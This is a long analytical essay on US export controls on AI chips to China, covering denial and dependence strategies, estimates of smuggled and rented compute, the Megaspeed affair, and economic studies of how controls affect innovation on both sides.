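The United States once aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough, and that the United States should have as large a lead as possible in technologies as fundamental as advanced chips. The October 2022 export control rule came three weeks later.

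The strategy has supporters in both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three bills, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, champions the AI Overwatch Act. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues against selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Amodei isn't neutral either, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

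Their best argument is that Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers, so an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to Chinese compute and takes little business from Huawei. If each of the ten approved companies bought its reported maximum of 100,000 H200s, China would gain about a million H100-equivalents. Chinese manufacturers will produce only about 1.1 million in 2026, so China could nearly double its supply of new compute without solving any of its problems with lithography or memory.

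Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers would do little to raise its output until SMIC and CXMT can make more chips. This weakens the usual objection to the restrictions, made by Huang, that they give Huawei a protected market at home, as Napoleon's blockade did for French cotton spinners.

This reply gets stronger with time. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, Huawei will have more chips to sell by 2028 and will need buyers for them. The case for denial is therefore strongest if the next few years matter most, for example because AI systems soon become decisive in war or in AI research. It is weaker if the contest lasts decades, because Huawei's future customers then matter more.

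### Dependence: sell the follower lesser chips

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, described the other strategy bluntly in July 2025. He said the United States should keep its best chips but sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a similar case, and so has Huang, whose company would earn revenue from the sales.

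Their argument is strongest on software, which improves as demanding customers use it. Every Chinese team that stays on CUDA deprives Huawei of revenue and experience and helps fund Nvidia's next chip. In terms of Gan's model, selling chips speeds up the leader and is meant to slow the follower's own progress by weakening Chinese chipmakers. But it also gives Chinese AI companies more compute, which speeds that progress up.

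The January 2026 rule shows how much the official aim had changed. It was meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a standard that still allows China to come very close.

This strategy also requires a chip that is better than Huawei's but worse than the best American one, and that range keeps moving. The H200 does about twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should have about the same TPP as the H200 and twice its memory bandwidth. The United States would then have to offer something better, probably a Blackwell chip, to keep customers who can get a 960DT. Huawei's shortage of chips would delay this problem, because a customer who can't get a 960DT may still want an H200.

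Reliable supply also matters, and American policy has made supply very unreliable. Chinese companies could buy the A800 for about a year before the United States banned it. They lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and could buy it again that summer. A company deciding whether to spend years writing software for CUDA has to expect more such changes. Alternating between selling chips and banning them may therefore be worse than doing either consistently, because sales strengthen Chinese AI companies while each new ban gives them another reason to prepare to do without Nvidia.

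The two camps agree more about controls on chipmaking equipment than about controls on chips. Selling China chips can't keep it dependent for long if it can also buy the equipment to make equally good ones. The January rule eased the terms for finished chips and left the controls on equipment and HBM in place.

### Beijing limits its own companies

By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports.

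The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Even at $20,000 each, that many chips would cost $12 billion, five times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Deliveries before that quarter had been negligible. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026.

Hong Kong may have been chosen for legal reasons. When the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But the January US rule kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites outside China. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so storing the chips there could satisfy both governments.

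Beijing's restrictions are selective. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. This is a sensible way to protect an infant industry, because Chinese companies get Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Huawei keeps the customers it can serve.

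The policy is expensive for Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was evidently willing to impose that cost to gain independence. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with banned Blackwell chips.

Beijing can decide how dependent its companies become, which is a serious problem for the dependence strategy. It can let in enough Nvidia chips to help them train better models and still reserve much of the market for Huawei. Beijing's control also weakens Huang's argument against denying China chips, since Huawei has a partly protected market even when the United States is willing to sell.

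Looser American export controls would probably have slowed China's move to domestic chips rather than prevented it, because China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. Those who favor keeping China dependent on American chips can argue that the bans taught Beijing to distrust American suppliers. There is some truth in this, as Chinese companies were still buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers in 2024, before the ban on the H20.

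Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The card is a weaker product that American rules allow. If Beijing lets most of those cards in, CUDA will keep a large base of Chinese users even without the H200.

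## How do Chinese firms still use American chips?

Chinese AI companies get most of their computing power from foreign chips. They bought some of these chips legally before the United States banned them, got some through smugglers, and use many in rented data centres outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much computing power each source had provided, mostly up to the end of 2025.

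| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

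The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Without the rented chips, it is 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10% for China.

A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and for serving users, and it also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. But the second method involves more guesswork, and its author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

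### Why access matters as much as production

A company that trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia gets the same model as one that trains it on Nvidia chips in California. In Gan's model, the follower's own research depends on how much compute it has, regardless of where the chips come from. Access to the leader's chips therefore lets Chinese AI companies stay fairly close to American ones while SMIC and CXMT are still years behind. Before the H200 went on sale to China, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese labs could use it to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, at roughly 50% higher cost.

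Chinese developers have relied on foreign chips from the start. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

Access to American chips is less secure than domestic production, because the United States can withdraw it. It also gives Chinese factories no practice in making chips. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the chips to be physically present. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers rented computing power more than sufficient for training the most advanced models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work.

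### Legal purchases and the stock they left behind

China made most of its legal purchases of American chips between a chip's launch and the rule that banned it, according to figures ChinaTalk took from Epoch AI's data.

| Nvidia chip | On sale to China | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
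| H800 | 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100-equivalents. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and outsiders must guess how many went to China. Nvidia made the other three Nvidia chips for the Chinese market, so its accounts give a better idea of how many went there.

Chinese firms built up a useful stock of American chips in the short time before new sales were banned. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for less than seven months, yet it contributed nearly twice as much compute as the A100 did in two years. Those chips remain in Chinese data centres, where they can work for years. Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory in the same way.

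H100-equivalents understate the value of the H20, whose strength is memory bandwidth. In total bandwidth, 1.5 million H20s match about 1.8 million H100s, which makes them a large resource for generating text.

Licensed sales in 2026 have added little to Chinese firms' supply of American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200s in China, according to the newsletter AI Central. At $20,000 or more per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October would amount to at most 120,000 chips, some of which may still be in Hong Kong.

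### How much do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two separate ones, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips for sale inside it.

The first estimate starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say were missing or diverted. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to allow for cases that nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

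total smuggled = genuine cases found / share of smuggling detected

If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detect 25% of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central guess, then 800,000 were smuggled in total. The total would be 2 million if investigators detect 10%, and 250,000 if they detect 80%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

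Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. In the indictment, they specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If either allegation turned out to be badly wrong, the estimate would change a lot.

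Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Some sellers talk to journalists because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which would put the total anywhere from just under 8,000 to 1.8 million chips.

The central results of the two methods, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, are fairly close. Other researchers have published similar figures, but these don't provide independent confirmation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from CNAS, another Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed its assumptions about sellers. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's central figure for 2025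 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis uses different evidence and arrives at a higher figure than Epoch AI's central estimate, though its figure also covers most of another year. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is enough for 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so the number of H100-equivalents would be higher.

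Part of the evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of the mismatch has an innocent explanation, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product first. If a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese server and later sells it to China, China records an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. The mismatch shows that servers reached China indirectly, but not that they contained banned chips, since the same customs category also includes ordinary servers that China can buy freely.

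The prices are better evidence that the servers contain AI chips. Servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server, so many of them probably do. But the chip can't be identified from the price, and neither can whether somebody had a licence for it.

SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of such trade in the public figures for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, this would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts each. The public 2026 figures therefore support less than a third of the claim. The rest depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. One of its methods compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number in known data centres outside China. Chips stored in a warehouse, or running in a data centre that SemiAnalysis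 hasn't found, would look like smuggled ones.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also got around the 2020 rule that stopped TSMC from manufacturing its chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC made an estimated two million or more processor dies for the Ascend 910B after that rule took effect and shipped them to companies acting for Huawei. TSMC's official customer for the chips was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Engineers discovered the scheme when they took apart an Ascend 910B and found that its die matched the ones TSMC was making for Sophgo.

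TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed all the rules. In July 2025 it was under American investigation and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion. The match between the dies is well supported, but it doesn't establish what TSMC knew about its customer. The total of two million is an estimate. SemiAnalysis attributes the problem to weak checks of the end customer's identity.

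TSMC's two million dies could have supplied nearly all of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together needed about 1.9 million dies because each 910C contains two. SMIC was also making the same dies in large numbers, so Huawei probably ended up with more dies than it had memory for.

Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese companies, but many of these chips contain a Taiwanese processor die and South Korean memory. This makes China look less self-sufficient than ChinaTalk's table suggests.

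### Renting chips in other countries

American rules freely allowed Chinese firms to rent Nvidia chips abroad until November 2026. A Singapore data-centre executive quoted by TechSpot called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese firms that wanted to use the best hardware legally. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

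Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI compute from data centres abroad, Kok and colleagues report. If the chips inside China amount to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, as in ChinaTalk's table, a 30% share means that Chinese firms rent the equivalent of about 780,000 H100s abroad. ChinaTalk's own estimate is about a million. It adds up known and reported projects, with a range for each, and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered projects.

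King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits on the amount Chinese firms rent. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, and subtracting chips reserved for leading American AI labs left 11 million. Further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could rent, and Chinese firms would have to rent all of them to reach the limit. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit.

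The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would say. A count of reported deals can also be too high, since a data centre may open late or serve other customers too.

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) puts this at about a third of China's AI compute. That implies a total of about 8.4 million, including 5.6 million inside China, three times ChinaTalk's count. If domestic production and imports had grown more slowly than this implies, rented chips would have supplied more than a third of Chinese firms' compute.

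ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use American chips in data centers abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with each other, and they are all in the same building. Beijing's limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger problem.

### The Megaspeed affair

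By November 2025, Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the main reason to suspect that Megaspeed sent chips to China, though some of them may have been in storage or in transit. Megaspeed was also under investigation for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. Renting chips to them was generally legal at the time, but shipping restricted chips to China required a licence.

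The US Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls.

The most serious allegations remain unproven. The New York Times reported that American officials suspected Alice Huang of being a Chinese spy, recruited partly to persuade Nvidia to make its best chips more available to Chinese companies. Beijing rejects this, and David Sacks and Elon Musk, who both advise President Trump, have also questioned it. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control office. The Information alleged in a headline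 that the relationship enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China.

In late November, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned in China, turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but it doesn't show who sent them or whether Nvidia knew. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his written statement. He said he believed that Nvidia had complied with every export control law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. To the best of his knowledge, he said, Megaspeed had not diverted any. He also said that he didn't believe he had given Alice Huang confidential information, had not thought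 she was a spy, and had received no government warning about her.

These denials mostly concern what Huang knew or believed, so the chips in Shanghai don't contradict them. His critics argue that he should have known more. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness".

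Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, where the leaders of both parties attacked Nvidia's record (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that the company preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify selling chips to China.

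### What the November rule did to overseas projects

Chinese companies hurried to secure overseas capacity just before the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. Several projects stalled within days. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. According to Nanos and colleagues, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

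Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might cut its long-term target for data centres. An analyst at Maybank expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent chips from larger Chinese rivals.

These are the first reactions to a rule less than a month old. Suppliers may have stopped shipments only until their lawyers work out what is still legal, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. The rule also still allows Chinese firms to rent chips in data centres inside the United States. The American government can monitor these data centres more easily than those abroad, but it doesn't yet require their owners to report Chinese customers.

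If overseas chips made up a third of Chinese firms' compute, losing them all would make the ratio of American to Chinese compute 1.5 times as large. Rhodium Group modelled a tougher policy that would also stop smuggling and end H200 sales. In that scenario, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself.

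## Do export controls slow the follower's innovation or speed it up?

Past controls seem to have had both effects. Chinese firms that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 then did more research and filed more patents than similar firms. Firms that the United States later put on its Entity List shrank, and a World Bank study found that they also filed fewer patents. Other studies of the same list found more patents, or no change in research spending. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each control restricted and how economists measured innovation.

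### The China rule of 2007

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell certain dual-use goods to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. Exporters struggled to work out which Chinese firms had military ties, and many avoided any sale that might expose them to a penalty.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how Chinese importers responded to the 2007 rule. The 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. The study compares firms that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped ones. Comparing the same firms before and after 2007 would not have been enough, because Chinese research was growing quickly anyway.

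This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in affected firms − change in comparison firms

Suppose that 12% of firms in each group filed a patent in a typical year before the rule, and that afterwards 20% of the affected firms and 17% of the others did. The affected firms' share rose by 8 percentage points and the others' by 5, so the estimated effect of the rule is 3 points. The study's actual estimate is 2.8 points.

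The subtraction gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but economists can check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand, and in research and patenting they were. Some doubt remains because officials kept the goods with the most military value under the rule and dropped others. If Beijing was giving extra support to militarily useful industries at the time, the subtraction would count some of the effect of that support as an effect of the rule.

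The rule cut affected firms' imports of restricted goods by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, compared with the other group, so suppliers outside the United States replaced only part of what the firms had lost. The firms' research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1% and those on other subjects by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than replacing lost inputs. Private firms accounted for most of the increase.

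Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, while their other applications barely changed. The percentage is large partly because the starting point was so low. The average supplier went from about 0.02 related applications a year to about 0.09, which is roughly one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. The true response may have been smaller, because the tax records that identify these suppliers begin only in 2014 and would omit any firm that had tried to make the restricted goods and given up by then.

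The evidence on patents is firmer than the evidence on R&D spending. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar one, the increase in patents was still clear, but the increase in R&D was no longer distinguishable from chance. The 49.1% figure also depends on how the study treats firms with no R&D. Only about a third of the firms reported any R&D before 2007, and a percentage increase from zero is not meaningful. The study includes such firms by using a mathematical transformation, but this makes the result depend partly on the units used to measure spending. The 3.6 percentage point rise in the share of firms doing any R&D is a safer figure.

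### Firms on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted particular goods, the Entity List restricts particular organisations. Most Chinese firms on the list face a presumption of denial for almost everything that American export rules cover, so they usually lose access to much more than one input.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a study by World Bank economists, used a global patent database to compare 182 firms listed under US export controls with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listing reduced firms' patent applications by 9.9%. The fall was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them, so the listed firms' patents also became less influential on average.

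The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents after listing, and may have filed more. American inventors had contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the American, European and international systems between 2002 and 2012. Much of the decline seems to have happened because listing ended this joint work. Listed firms also worked less with Europeans and more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

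The restrictions also affected Chinese firms that weren't on the list. Those in the same technical fields as the listed firms filed somewhat fewer patents, as did those in fields that build on those technologies. But firms in fields that supply ideas to the restricted fields filed slightly more. The increase fits the response of Chinese suppliers to the 2007 rule, since a firm that can't buy from Americans has to look for suppliers closer to home.

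*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts up to 2024 instead of patents. In its sample of 149 listed firms, listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing.

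The researchers suggest that restricting what a firm can buy reduces its sales so much because its products get worse without American components, because it can't make enough of them, or because customers see the listing as a warning.

They found no significant change in solvency and concluded that listing makes firms smaller but, on average, doesn't drive them out of business. Their data can't really establish the second part, because the sample includes only those of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms with at least three years of accounts after listing. A firm that collapsed within two years would be left out. The accounts also don't show whether a listed firm had moved some of its business to a new company, which would make the damage look worse than it was.

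### Do listed firms innovate more?

Several other studies find that export controls speed up the follower's innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) review them in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. Anwar and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024) found increases in listed firms' patents or in their R&D relative to total assets. Hu and colleagues (2024) also found an increase in R&D relative to assets, but little or no change in patents.

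That ratio can rise without any increase in research. If a firm with assets of 100 million yuan spends 5 million on R&D, its ratio is 5%. If its assets fall to 94 million and its spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3%. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that something like this happened. They studied companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022, and matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones. Listed firms' assets fell by about 6%, while their R&D spending didn't change significantly. But the fall in assets disappeared when they used a different method, and it can't explain why some studies found more patents.

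Government subsidies to the listed firms rose by about 23% in the year of listing. The increase went mainly to firms facing a presumption of denial. Firms whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up their inventories instead. Both responses could have kept research going for a while, so the unchanged R&D spending doesn't mean the listing did the firms no harm.

### What happens to the leader's firms

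Export controls can backfire by slowing the leader's own invention, as in Krugman's model. Several studies have therefore looked at the American firms that lose customers because of the controls.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examines 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US added to an export control list between 2010 and 2022. Within 20 days of an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Compared with similar exporters, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%.

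These suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared that the goods would end up with a listed firm or that more listings would follow. Three years later they still hadn't made up the loss with new customers in the United States or in allied countries. The listed Chinese firms adapted better, replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at firms from other countries that already supplied the listed firms.

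CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes the $130 billion loss to the chip controls of October 2022, but the figure covers more than a decade of listings in many industries. CSIS also warns of a possible "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, weaker products and still lower revenue. The New York study offers little support for this. The suppliers' capital spending didn't fall significantly, though the study doesn't measure R&D.

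CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares R&D spending at 30 large chip companies, grouped by whether they had told investors that the October 2022 controls affected them. The affected companies spent 68% more on R&D in the two years after the controls than in the two years before, while the unaffected companies spent 27% more.

It is hard to believe that the controls raised R&D growth by 41 percentage points, as a difference-in-differences comparison would imply. The two groups clearly weren't on parallel paths, because the controls targeted AI chips and the equipment to make them, and so affected the companies that gained most from the AI boom. CSIS names the boom and government subsidies as likely explanations. Its figures show that research didn't collapse, but the same companies might have spent even more on it if they had kept all their Chinese sales.

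The CSIS comparison for Huawei's 2019 listing is more useful because the AI boom had barely begun. R&D rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. Losing sales to one very large customer doesn't seem to have held back research at these companies.

The most alarming figures describe something that hasn't happened. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, from a Washington think tank, models a complete end to American chip sales in China, including the ordinary memory and analog chips that the controls mostly leave alone. Using 2024 sales, American firms would lose $77 billion of revenue in the first year. The industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on R&D, so ITIF calculates the loss of research as:

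$77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion

That is about a quarter of the industry's R&D. In a milder case, where Entity List restrictions cost American firms a tenth of their Chinese sales, the same calculation gives about $1.4 billion.

Both results assume that research falls in proportion to revenue. A company that expects strong demand elsewhere may maintain its research and accept lower profits for a few years, which would be consistent with the steady capital spending in the New York study. The assumption is more reasonable for a company with few other customers.

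In ITIF's model, Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost revenue, while firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion. If the leader is the United States and its allies, about four-fifths of the money would stay with the leader. But this depends on the allies continuing to sell what American firms can't. If they joined the controls, Chinese firms would face less competition for those customers.

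CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* argues that the relative position of American firms matters more than their lost sales, and that the main danger is that foreign competitors undercut the controls and help China reach the frontier sooner. That is a good reason to count the follower's losses as well as the leader's. The leader's losses still matter, because a firm's relative position also depends on how much research it can afford.

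Export controls can also hurt the exporting country's firms outside the restricted trade. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that firms affected by American controls on exports to Russia in 2014 also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so these side effects may matter more now.

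### Why the results differ

The studies of Chinese firms look less contradictory side by side.

| Study | What the control restricted | Effect on the firm's size | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Certain goods | Sales down 3.4% | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Sales to named firms | Not measured | Patents down 9.9% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Sales to named firms | Revenue down 58% | Not measured |
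| Hayakawa and Yang | Sales to named firms | Assets down about 6% | No significant change in R&D |

The severity of the controls probably explains part of the difference. Firms affected by the 2007 rule lost some inputs but kept almost all their sales, so they could still pay engineers to work on alternatives. A firm that has lost more than half its revenue has the same reason to innovate but much less money, and it may also have lost its American research partners. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because the studies cover different firms and years.

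The US government also doesn't choose firms for the Entity List at random. Before listing, the firms in Albertson and colleagues' sample had about five times the revenue of the average unlisted firm in the same database. Matching helps researchers find similar unlisted firms, but Huawei has no close Chinese equivalent. The 2007 study has a better comparison group, because officials had considered restricting the goods in both groups.

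**Whether China can make or buy a substitute** matters at least as much. The 2007 rule covered 59 categories, with electrical equipment and machinery among the largest. Chinese suppliers could plausibly learn to make many of these goods, and some were available from other countries. EUV machines have no such substitute. The 2007 results are therefore a better guide to etching tools, where Chinese firms have been gaining customers, than to advanced lithography. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that listing did less harm in sectors where Chinese technology was already close to American technology.

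Patents are an imperfect measure of technology. Liu and colleagues counted minor utility patents as well as invention patents, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. Some of the extra activity after 2007 may therefore have been modest adaptation, although the number of invention patents that examiners later granted also rose. Even a good patent is weak evidence that a company can manufacture well, because a chipmaker can patent a new way to print fine circuits and still throw away most of the large dies it makes.

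If Beijing gives a firm more subsidies because Washington has listed it, an estimate of the listing's total effect should include the effect of that money, but an estimate of whether losing a supplier makes a firm more inventive should try to remove it. The studies mostly estimate the total effect, so a result of no change could mean that the listing did nothing, or that it did serious harm and state money offset it.

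### Why nobody has measured the effect on the AI chip lag

None of these studies shows whether export controls have lengthened or shortened China's lag in frontier AI chips. Liu and colleagues' data end in 2013, and Cao and colleagues used a patent database that predates the October 2022 controls. Albertson and colleagues have more recent data, but they cover company finances rather than technology.

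More years of data wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. Difference-in-differences needs a group that the policy didn't affect, and the 2022 controls cover the whole of China. The method also removes any change that is the same in both groups. If the controls persuaded Beijing to support every Chinese chipmaker, listed and unlisted firms would both do more research, and comparing them would miss what could be the most important effect of the controls.

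Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before it was added to the US Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang. Over the same period, its best AI chip went from ahead of Nvidia's on paper to well behind it, and losing TSMC as a manufacturer was almost certainly part of the reason. A study that measured only research spending would find a strong response and miss that Huawei's chips had fallen behind. The extra research could still lead to better chips later if it helps to improve Chinese factories and tools.

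Researchers could look for a comparison inside the chip industry, much as Liu and colleagues did with the draft list. For example, they could compare Chinese progress in controlled and uncontrolled tools. But the United States tends to control the tools that are hardest to make, so slow progress in those might reflect the difficulty of the engineering as much as the controls.

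## How does research knowledge pass between the two countries?

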